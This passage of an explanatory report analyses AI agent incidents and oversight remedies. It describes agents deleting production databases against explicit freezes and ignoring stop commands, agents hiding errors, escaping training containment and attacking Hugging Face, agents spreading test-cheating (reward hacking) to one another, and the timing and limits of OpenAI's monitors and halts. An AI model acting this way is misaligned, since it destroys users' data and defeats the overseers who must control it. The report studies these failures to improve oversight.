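| Users can't tell where information came from | 184 (41%) | 40 (17%) |
| Nobody notices the error in time | 114 (25%) | 38 (16%) |
| Users can't easily pause or limit the agent | 45 (10%) | 36 (15%) |
| The failure is visible, but there is no time to stop it | 6 (1%) | 54 (22%) |
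| Old permissions extend to new activities | 16 (4%) | 28 (12%) |
| Users come to depend on the agent | 49 (11%) | 5 (2%) |

All 12 modes appear at both levels of autonomy. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly a result of their method, because they developed the modes from a collection of mostly low-autonomy incidents. The high-autonomy incidents also come mostly from later years, so some of the differences between the levels may be differences between older and newer products. The researchers draw no conclusions from the sizes of the counts.

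The same mode can have different causes. An agent may do more than the user asked because of a vague request, poor training, or a communication error between two programs. The fifth row of the table does rule out one kind of operator error. In 54 of the high-autonomy incidents, people had no meaningful chance to stop the agent, so a supervisor's failure to step in wasn't a mistake. Someone may still have erred earlier by giving the agent too much access, as Amazon said had happened with Kiro.

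As AI systems become more autonomous, their failures more often result in actions than in wrong answers. Deloitte's Australian firm delivered a government report with invented references, and an outside academic who read it found the errors. By contrast, an agent made by Lovable, a company whose software builds websites, wrote a reversed login check that let in the people it should have blocked. More than 170 applications went live with the fault before anyone caught it.

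Agents can also harm people who never used them. An agent exploring a gym's booking system removed another member from a waiting list. When the user asked it to undo this, it reported that it couldn't restore the person's place.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, a company founder was building software with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a freeze and repeatedly told the agent not to change anything. The agent ran destructive commands anyway and deleted the production database, which held the company's real data. It then reported that it had acted without permission.

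Kumar and colleagues coded the agent as semi-autonomous because it issued several important commands without approval for each one, but within a task the user had delegated.

Design flaw is the better label for this incident, because nothing in the system enforced the freeze, and that weakness existed before the agent ran. The founder's instructions were clear, but the agent didn't follow them. Wang and colleagues point out that a ban typed into a prompt is only one more request for the agent to weigh against others. A coder who stopped at the nearest person would record operator error, since the founder was the only person there. His mistake, if he made one, was to rely on an agent that could reach live data.

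The same failure mode looks quite different at low autonomy. In Germany, an Amazon Alexa speaker started playing loud music at 2 am while its owner was out, and he couldn't stop it from his phone. The police eventually went in and unplugged it. Both the owner and the founder lacked control, but the founder learned of the deletion only when it was complete.

Similar deletions followed with other companies' agents:

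- A Google agent that was clearing one project's temporary files deleted an entire section of the user's drive, with a command that bypasses the recycle bin.
- An Anthropic agent that was tidying a desktop removed a folder with about 15 years of family photographs.
- An agent called OpenClaw began deleting a user's email and ignored repeated commands to stop. By the time she reached her computer and shut it down, more than 200 emails were gone.
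- Several developers reported that GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model, had deleted their files and databases without permission, according to OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026).

Similar incidents at several companies make it less likely that one careless user or one bad product explains the Replit case. They don't show how often agents delete things, because nobody has counted the tasks agents finished without trouble.

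An accident's category also depends on its details. In the PocketOS deletion, the agent used an access key that someone had issued to manage web domains. The key could also delete the live database and its backups, and nothing made this obvious. The agent shouldn't have deleted the database and the key shouldn't have allowed it, so this accident had two design flaws.

### The agent in the operator's place

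Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, offer a way to look behind the agent's last action. They divide causes into three kinds:

- **System factors** come from how developers built the agent. They include its training data, its standing instructions and the code that connects the model to its tools.
- **Contextual factors** come from the situation, such as a vague task, a tool with too much access, or a web page with malicious text.
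- **Cognitive errors** are failures by the agent to notice something, understand it, choose well or carry out the choice. The researchers use the term for observable behaviour and don't assume that agents think as people do.

Cognitive errors come last in the chain and are produced by system and contextual factors. In the Replit case, the cognitive error was the agent's bad choice. Its access to live data was a contextual factor, and any weakness in how Replit had trained or instructed it to handle a freeze would be a system factor.

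System factors are design flaws. Contextual factors are more mixed. A vague task may be the user's mistake, excessive access is usually a setup error, and malicious text is deliberate misuse. Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that system and contextual factors can be hard to separate, and advise choosing the label that best suggests a remedy.

Their framework borrows from human-factors methods such as HFACS, and it puts the agent's cognitive errors where HFACS puts the pilot's unsafe acts. An investigator who concludes that the agent misread the request still has to explain why, just as they would if a pilot had misread a dial.

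Only a person, however, can commit operator error, so when an agent takes over a task, its mistakes will usually count as design flaws, like the one in Dropbox's upgrade script. The share of agent incidents attributed to operator error is therefore almost certain to fall, and that fall is weak evidence that the work has become safer.

To trace a failure back past the agent's last action, investigators need records that the public rarely sees. Ezell and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a malicious email extract confidential data. Researchers reported it and Microsoft fixed it. Public information shows that the filters failed, but not whether the model mistook the email's instructions for the user's or recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. Those two faults may need different repairs. To tell them apart, investigators would need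 the agent's activity logs and written reasoning, though the reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its output.

Such records may be deleted or never stored. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI let some approved customers have nothing stored. The Agent Incident Registry also has gaps, since the sources for 390 of its 487 records don't show whether any safeguard worked or failed.

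### Failures in systems with several AI components

Many products combine several AI components. One may search for documents, another may write an answer from them, and a third may decide which tools to use. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, analysed 150 failures of such systems, 97 from open-source projects and 53 from anonymous companies. They classified each failure by where it began.

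| Category | Failures | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 38 | 25.3% | A search index is out of date |
| Generation | 31 | 20.7% | The model invents an answer from irrelevant documents |
| Tool | 29 | 19.3% | One slow tool holds up every other request |
| Orchestration | 28 | 18.7% | The system repeats a failed step endlessly |
| Integration | 24 | 16.0% | Two components encode text differently |

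In one retrieval failure, a scheduled job rebuilt a company's search index with a new model for measuring similarity between texts, while the part that handled users' questions kept the old one. The two models' measurements didn't match, so the search returned irrelevant documents, and the language model wrote fluent answers from them. No one investigated until nine days later, after a user complained. Either similarity model would have worked if both parts had used it, so this is a good example of emergent interaction, although whoever set up the job could have prevented it.

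Paul and Nandy included a failure only if the system had at least two interacting AI components, so their study can't show how common interaction failures are among AI failures overall. Even within the sample, the interaction didn't necessarily cause the failure. The closest figure for how many it did cause is the 34% that grew as they passed from one component to others.

In 51% of the study's cases, the system kept running and passed its automatic health checks while giving wrong results. These silent failures took 4.2 days to detect on average, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. Outage reports and news stories mostly cover failures that somebody noticed quickly, so they probably undercount silent ones.

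The two coders reached a kappa of 0.84 only after two rounds of reconciling their labels, so the figure doesn't measure independent agreement. One example also looks wrong. Paul and Nandy blame lost results on a number that changed from 0.85 to 0.85000000000000001 as it passed between a Python program and a TypeScript one, but both languages treat those two values as equal in their standard number format. This doesn't discredit the other cases, but outsiders can't check the 53 anonymous ones.

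A second line of research is on teams of AI agents that divide a task between them. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) developed MAST, a classification of 14 ways such teams fail, and applied it to 1,642 recorded runs. They attributed 44.2% of the failures to system design, 32.3% to misalignment between agents and 23.5% to poor checking of the result.

The middle figure includes cases in which one agent did its part badly, so it doesn't measure emergent interaction alone. The shares also changed as the research developed. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) still quotes an earlier version, in which the three figures were 42%, 37% and 21% and the first category was called "specification issues". A version based on 150 runs gave 37%, 31% and 31%. In all three versions, failures between agents made up roughly a third.

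According to the abstract of *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, human annotators agreed well while developing the scheme, with a kappa of 0.88. A language model then labelled the larger set of runs. The runs were older models' attempts at benchmark tasks, so nobody was harmed, and current agents may fail in different proportions.

Samples of this size can reveal the main kinds of failure but are likely to miss rare ones. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tested this on 3,211 failed runs. Fifty runs revealed every broad category of failure but only 81% of the 26 detailed categories. Finding 99% of those took 2,000 runs.

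MAST also assumes that all the agents work for the same owner. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) extends the idea to agents that serve different people and keep information private. An act that is loyal to one owner can then be a failure for another. Suppose two companies' agents negotiate a delivery date, each under instructions not to reveal its company's deadline. Both may follow their instructions and still settle on a date that suits neither company. That would be a pure case of emergent interaction, but few, if any, such cases are on the public record so far. Wang and colleagues found no agents acting for parties with conflicting interests in their 695 incidents.

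### What developers disclose

Developers can see logs that outsiders cannot, and some now publish accounts of their own agents' misbehaviour. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published six cases in September 2026. It published four more in October, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. In the best-known case, in July of that year, OpenAI's agents escaped its control and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI and two independent firms published technical reports on the attack in August, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

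Press accounts give enough detail to sort some of OpenAI's disclosures, though only roughly.

| What happened | Closest category |
|---|---|
| Agents hid errors, misused credentials or moved files online | Design flaw |
| Agents in separate test environments communicated with each other | Design flaw, perhaps with emergent interaction |
| Agents used a public wiki to share tips on cheating in tests | Design flaw and emergent interaction |
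| Several agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face | Design flaw and emergent interaction |
| Agents were involved in incidents with financial, medical and government data | Too little detail to say |

The first two rows come from the six September cases. Kanchwala's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* reports that these cases involved unreleased models during training and evaluation. The models' behaviour came from their training, and the test environments failed to contain it. Both faults existed before the incidents.

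The next two rows involve agents that influenced each other. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had turned a wiki into a message board where they exchanged advice on cheating in the company's evaluations. They made more than 15,000 edits, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. Shepparton News reported that agents in the Hugging Face case swapped notes at least once on how to get into OpenAI's own network. These accounts show that agents communicated, but not how much difference it made, because some agents might have behaved just as badly alone.

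As far as the published accounts show, no person intended the July incident at Hugging Face, so it counts as an accident rather than deliberate misuse. To Hugging Face, though, it would have looked like an ordinary cyberattack, and someone classifying it from the company's logs alone could easily label it deliberate misuse.

None of the cases is clearly an operator error, partly because these agents were running tests with little human involvement, so few operators could have made a mistake. OpenAI's wording is another reason. It called the wiki case an instance of misalignment, meaning an AI system's failure to follow human intentions, which places the fault in the model. If an employee had left a test environment open that day, that would have been an operator error, but the term "misalignment" would not show it.

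The number of disclosures also depends heavily on disclosure rules. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes the September cases as the first under a new framework. The company also introduced an internal process for reporting safety problems, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). Before that, OpenAI had reportedly known about the wiki case for weeks without announcing it, and it said the industry had no clear standard for reporting such incidents. A chart by publication date would show a surge in the autumn, although two of the October cases, which OpenAI rated "critical", came to light only months after they happened.

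Other collections also depend on who publishes. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, includes 24 incidents from public sources. Of these, 21 came from Anthropic's reports on its own models and three from an OpenAI blog post. The split reflects how open each company is at least as much as how its models behave, and a company that published nothing would have no incidents listed.

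### Cheating that spreads between agents

Incident reports can show that agents were in contact, but not what would have happened otherwise. Finding that out requires running the same agents with and without contact. Vaid (2026) did this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, using 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and fixing the design and predictions of each experiment in advance. "Reward hacking" means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

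Each agent received a programming problem and tests to check its code. One test was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade agents from getting around the tests and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task properly. An agent counted as cheating if it broke these instructions to pass the faulty test.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of the code teammates had submitted in the previous round. The record labelled each submission "accepted" if it had passed the tests. Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

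In the first round, 33% of the team agents cheated, even though the record was still empty and gave them no example to follow. A further experiment traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. With that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents that had an empty team record and instructions without the sentence.

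These results show why testing agents one at a time can mislead. If each agent has a 7% chance of cheating and they act independently, a team of 16 has about a 69% chance (1 − 0.93¹⁶) of including at least one that cheats. Once the system accepts that agent's cheating, most of the others may copy it.

Vaid also showed agents the same cheat with different labels, to test whether they were following the team's approval or just using a method that worked. Both seem to matter. Cheating fell when the record added that an audit had reversed the acceptance, but only from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw them cheated.

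The largest experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours, with no labels, and one planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

The gap between 44% and 2% is weaker evidence of copying than it looks, because nobody assigned cheating neighbours at random. If some problems were easier to cheat on, cheaters would tend to have cheating neighbours even if nobody copied. The experiments that changed only the record don't have this weakness. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule, so the spread also had limits.

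Honest agents could slow the spread of cheating by posting warnings. In the networks, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12% with warnings and 30% without them. Earlier warnings worked better. In a separate experiment, 20% of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabelled cheat, but 82% did so if the cheat had already been accepted into the record.

This is the most direct evidence that AI agents can cause emergent interactions. The model and the rule were the same in each comparison, and cheating went from rare to nearly universal when what agents saw of each other's work changed. An inspector who examined one agent by itself would have seen a 7% rate of cheating. But the parts also had faults, since the test was wrong and the agents broke a rule. A coder who read one agent's submission afterwards would therefore probably record a design flaw and never look at the shared record.

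The evidence also comes from a test setting. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. GPT-5.6 Luna supplied 80% of the agents. Other models responded less strongly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. These results don't settle which company's models are safer in groups, because in another study Vaid cites, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

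## Which remedies worked, and how to divide oversight effort

Early warnings slowed the spread of cheating among Vaid's agents, so monitoring how agents influence each other can prevent some harm. But a company with a limited safety budget has to weigh this monitoring against training its staff and testing each system more thoroughly. Spending the most on whatever causes the most accidents can be a bad mistake, because a count of accidents doesn't show how much harm each one does or how many of them a remedy would prevent.

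### An invented budget

Suppose a company has 100 incidents a year and measures harm in points.

| Cause | Incidents | Harm per incident | Share prevented by one unit of effort | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator error | 60 | 1 | 10% | 6 |
| Design flaw | 25 | 2 | 40% | 20 |
| Emergent interaction | 15 | 6 | 10% | 9 |

Operator error causes most of the incidents, but effort spent on it prevents the least harm. Emergent interactions cause the most total harm (90 points, compared with 60 for operator error and 50 for design flaws). But a unit of effort spent on design flaws prevents more than twice as much harm as one spent on interactions, because design flaws are easier to fix.

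The ranking depends on the share of incidents that one unit of effort is assumed to prevent. If better tools raised that share from 10% to 25% for interaction incidents, the harm prevented would rise from 9 points to 22.5, and interactions would become the best target. Operator error would match design only if a unit of effort prevented a third of operator-error incidents.

The best target shouldn't necessarily get the whole budget either. Suppose each further unit spent on a target prevents the same percentage of its remaining incidents. A second unit on design then prevents 12 points of harm, but a third prevents only 7.2, less than the 9 from a first unit on interactions. A company that always chose the best remaining option would spend its first two units on design, the next three on interactions, and nothing on operator error until the eighth.

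The table also assumes that each remedy affects only its own category, but a design change can prevent accidents that investigators attribute to operators.

### Ground-proximity warnings

Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they misread a chart, make a navigational error or become distracted. Investigators usually attribute these collisions to the crew. US operators had been having several a year when, in 1975, the FAA ordered US airlines to install ground-proximity warning systems, which sound an alarm when an aircraft is dangerously close to terrain. Weener said in 1992 that the number then dropped to zero and stayed there until "several recent events".

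The alarm worked because it gave pilots a chance to recover from their mistakes, even though it didn't make them better navigators. A company that looked only at the recorded causes would probably have spent its money on navigation training instead.

Terrain collisions fell abruptly after the change, and later ones tended to involve aircraft without a working warning system or crews who ignored it. This suggests that the system helped, although the comparison covers only one country and other improvements in those years may have contributed. The lower rate of loss-of-control accidents in Airbus aircraft with envelope protection also suggests that design can prevent accidents in which pilots make mistakes.

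The warnings had a weakness that matters for AI oversight. Early systems gave many false alarms, and pilots got into the habit of checking their other instruments before reacting, even though they often had only a few seconds to pull up. Engineers later reduced the false alarms considerably. Weener wanted airlines to install the improved equipment and train pilots to respond to it at once, so even this design change needed some training to work fully.

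### Crew training

The evidence on training alone is less clear, because Baker and colleagues couldn't separate its effect on US airline pilots from that of better cockpit technology.

Aborted takeoffs show how hard it is to train people for rare events. Pilots learn to stop an aircraft on the runway and must demonstrate this in simulator checks, yet two-thirds of the decisions in the aborted-takeoff accidents Weener studied were wrong.

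Trained pilots may still choose correctly most of the time. Suppose crews make 1,000 such decisions and get 950 right. If ten of the right decisions and 20 of the wrong ones end in accidents, two-thirds of the accidents follow a wrong decision, although the crews were right 95% of the time. Accident data alone therefore can't show how well training works.

Weener proposed making simulator practice more realistic by recreating actual accidents, with burst tyres, engine failures, vibration and realistic weights. The same approach would suit people who supervise AI systems, who also need to recognise failures they have rarely or never seen. It would be less useful for failures that nobody has seen yet, since trainers would not know what to simulate.

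### Human approval

When human approval is required, a person must agree to an AI agent's proposed action before the agent takes it. This can stop a mistake that nobody predicted before it does any harm. If Replit's agent had needed approval for each destructive command, the company's founder could have refused. Amazon's mandatory peer review after the Kiro outage is a similar remedy.

However, people asked to check an automated recommendation may come to accept it without much scrutiny. Psychologists call this automation bias, and Wang and colleagues cite research showing it.

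Frequent requests are likely to make this worse. Suppose an agent asks for approval 200 times a day and one request in 1,000 is harmful. The reviewer will see a harmful request about once every five days. At 30 seconds per request, reviewing takes 100 minutes a day, nearly all of it spent approving harmless requests.

Now suppose the agent asks only before it deletes data, spends money or publishes something, and this cuts the requests to ten a day without leaving out any harmful ones. One request in 50 is then harmful, and the reviewer can spend ten minutes on each in the same total time. As with reducing false alarms in the cockpit, the risk is that the filter might miss something dangerous.

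OpenAI already does something like this for its own staff. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), the company generally requires employees who use its coding agent, Codex, to use a tool called Auto-Review. The tool looks for potentially dangerous operations and sends them back to the user.

A filter that checks actions one at a time can still miss a harmful plan. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model the company built to work alone for very long periods. Some of its steps looked acceptable separately but together led to an outcome nobody would have approved. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when a restriction blocked them, but this one often kept trying.

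Wang and colleagues conclude that approval checkpoints, lower autonomy and safety benchmarks would each miss some of the failures in their 695 incidents. They want users to have controls between delegating everything and reviewing every step. But their collection, like Weener's accidents, leaves out the cases where people stopped the harm.

Reviewers can also help, but far too little. In the English-test case, they overruled many of the software's flags but not nearly enough.

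### Testing and proof before release

If engineers remove a fault before release, it can't cause harm even when the system's supervisor is tired or distracted. Ordinary testing tries a sample of inputs, while formal verification uses a mathematical proof to show that a program has a stated property for every input in a given range.

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, would rather have an AI prove that its code is correct than have people review the code. The AI's mistakes do little damage because a small, separate program checks each proof and rejects invalid ones. This automatic check also avoids the main weakness of human approval, which is that people lose concentration.

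Until recently, such proofs were too expensive for most software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's Claude model proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs use) and found bugs that people had missed for years. The project started from existing tests that feed a program large numbers of unusual inputs to see if it crashes. Anthropic and its partner Theorem restated the expected results as mathematical properties of the compiled programs. Claude wrote the proofs, and a program called Rocq checked them.

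According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), work on the proofs took a few weeks. In the invented budget, if proofs took less effort, each unit of effort would prevent a larger share of design flaws, making design an even better target for oversight.

But each proof covers only what its authors specified. Anthropic's proofs apply to 239 test programs and to inputs under 64 megabytes. They also assume a simplified computer with one thread, fixed memory and a particular type of processor. They show that the test programs exit normally and don't misuse memory, but not that the libraries are free of other bugs.

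A program can run without crashing and still do the wrong thing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) examines software that breaks unwritten rules about how it should behave. Automated tools rarely detect such bugs. Lovable's agent, for example, wrote a reversed login check that could run without errors while letting in the wrong people. A proof could have caught the mistake, but only if someone had specified who should be allowed in.

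Writing the specification is therefore becoming the hard part. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to choosing what to prove and how to model the program. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in saying that experts are still necessary. But Succinct, a software company and a customer of such tools, reports a similar experience in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*. Preparing the definitions and theorem statements was harder than writing the proofs, because people had to check every line of the definitions and statements by hand.

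Proof therefore shifts human review to the specification more than it removes the need for review. Reading one specification carefully before release is a better use of attention than approving 200 actions a day. But if the reader misses a mistake, every copy of the program will have it. In HSE's analysis of control systems, specification was already the most common source of failures.

Problems can also arise where a verified program meets the rest of the system. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026) criticises the company Cryspen over a formally verified encryption library that gave wrong results because of a bug in an internal component it depended on. Cryspen could reasonably distinguish that component from the library, but users got corrupted results either way. A week later, in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026), Cryspen's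 Karthikeyan Bhargavan wrote about the need to state verification guarantees precisely and said the company had begun revising its documentation.

A similar gap appeared after Succinct announced a 2025 project to verify "all of the core" components of one of its products. Gunton later found that the work had established strong security properties for certain parts, but also described known limitations and recently discovered gaps.

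AI models themselves are harder to verify than ordinary code, because nobody has a complete mathematical definition of doing what the user wants. Developers mostly rely on tests, but OpenAI found that its tests before release had missed some of the long-running model's failures. In one case, employees told the model to post its results only on an internal channel, but the rules of the benchmark it was working on said to post them publicly. The model got around its restrictions and followed the benchmark's rules. A test that gave the model only one of those instructions would not have revealed the problem.

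OpenAI turned these failures into new tests and reports that models that did better on the tests also behaved more safely in use. This is a good reason to keep testing, but it also means some of the best tests come from failures that have already happened.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes a broader check called a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, about a system's risks. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes a safety review that covers both the model and its safeguards. According to 日本時事新聞, a model must pass this review before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before public release.

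A safety case makes people write down their assumptions, such as that a training environment has no connection to the internet, so that others can test them. But a safety case, like a specification, can leave out a hazard. The 1983 safety analysis of the Therac-25 did not consider programming errors, and a longer document with the same omission would not have protected the patients.

### Monitoring systems while they run

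Some failures appear only when systems run together. For example, one of Vaid's agents copied another's cheating. Monitoring can detect such failures even if nobody predicted them.

There is a precedent in aviation, where some airlines routinely analyse flight recorder data from flights that ended safely. Weener describes one airline that found 265 approaches outside its limits in 2,100 flights. Such approaches can lead to landing accidents. At the worldwide rate of about 1.5 hull losses per million flights, the airline would have to repeat those 2,100 flights more than 300 times to expect a single loss. Monitoring let it find and correct a common problem without waiting for a crash. Weener warns that airlines must not use the data to punish pilots.

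OpenAI now monitors a long-running model's whole sequence of actions as well as individual steps. To test this, OpenAI recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged that everything they missed was minor. This is encouraging, but the test used only situations that OpenAI already knew about, and the company graded the results itself.

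Monitoring also takes a lot of computing power. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, so a company would need roughly one extra computer for every five running models.

A warning is useful only if someone can act on it in time. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent got out of a closed training environment and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reports what happened next:

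1. About 12 minutes after the first successful question, an alert went off.
2. Three minutes later, a member of staff acknowledged it.
3. The training run should have stopped automatically, but it didn't.
4. About two and a half hours after the alert, staff stopped it by hand.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the system had worked that way on 20 September, and the employee had ordered a stop as soon as they saw the alert, the agent would have been online for about 16 minutes instead of more than two and a half hours. Nearly all of those 16 minutes would have passed before the order, so faster detection would now help much more than a faster halt.

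Halting an agent can't undo what it has already done, and some harm happens too quickly for anyone to intervene. The agent in the PocketOS case deleted the database and its backups in nine seconds. A halt that took 35 seconds would have come too late, but restricting the agent's access key or requiring approval for the deletion could have prevented the loss.

Control Room also stops model output if Control Room itself fails. This is sensible for research, where an unnecessary stop mostly wastes time, but it would be dangerous in a system that has to keep running. The Fire Scout drone, for example, crashed because it shut off its engine in the air. A central halt system also links jobs that were otherwise separate, so one failure can stop all of them. OpenAI seems to have accepted this risk deliberately.

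The most serious limitation is that a company can monitor only the systems it has access to. OpenAI's halt system covers its research computers, but a harmful interaction may involve another company's agents or a customer's software. US lawmakers have proposed mandatory "kill switches" for dangerous AI systems, but experts doubt they would be enough. Stan notes that large models run in data centres around the world, some of which their developers may not control, and that engineers build these networks of data centres so that no single failure can stop them.

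### Choosing a remedy for each kind of action

How fast an action does harm, and whether anyone can reverse it, may be a better guide to the right remedy than the category of cause. If an agent pays a firm's invoices, for example, engineers can restrict it to a list of approved suppliers and prove that the code enforces the list. A person can approve each new supplier, which might mean two careful decisions a week instead of hundreds of hurried ones. The firm can also monitor for problems that develop over many payments, such as its agent and a supplier's agent repeatedly "correcting" each other's invoices.

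The firm could also measure how well each remedy works. For example, it could add a few fake suppliers to the approval requests and count how many the reviewer rejects. If the reviewer caught only two out of ten, the firm would have good reason to spend less on approvals and more on checking suppliers automatically. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI tests its containment in a similar way, by having teams of its strongest models keep trying to break out of the training environment. Tests like these help estimate the share of incidents that a remedy prevents, which accident records rarely show.
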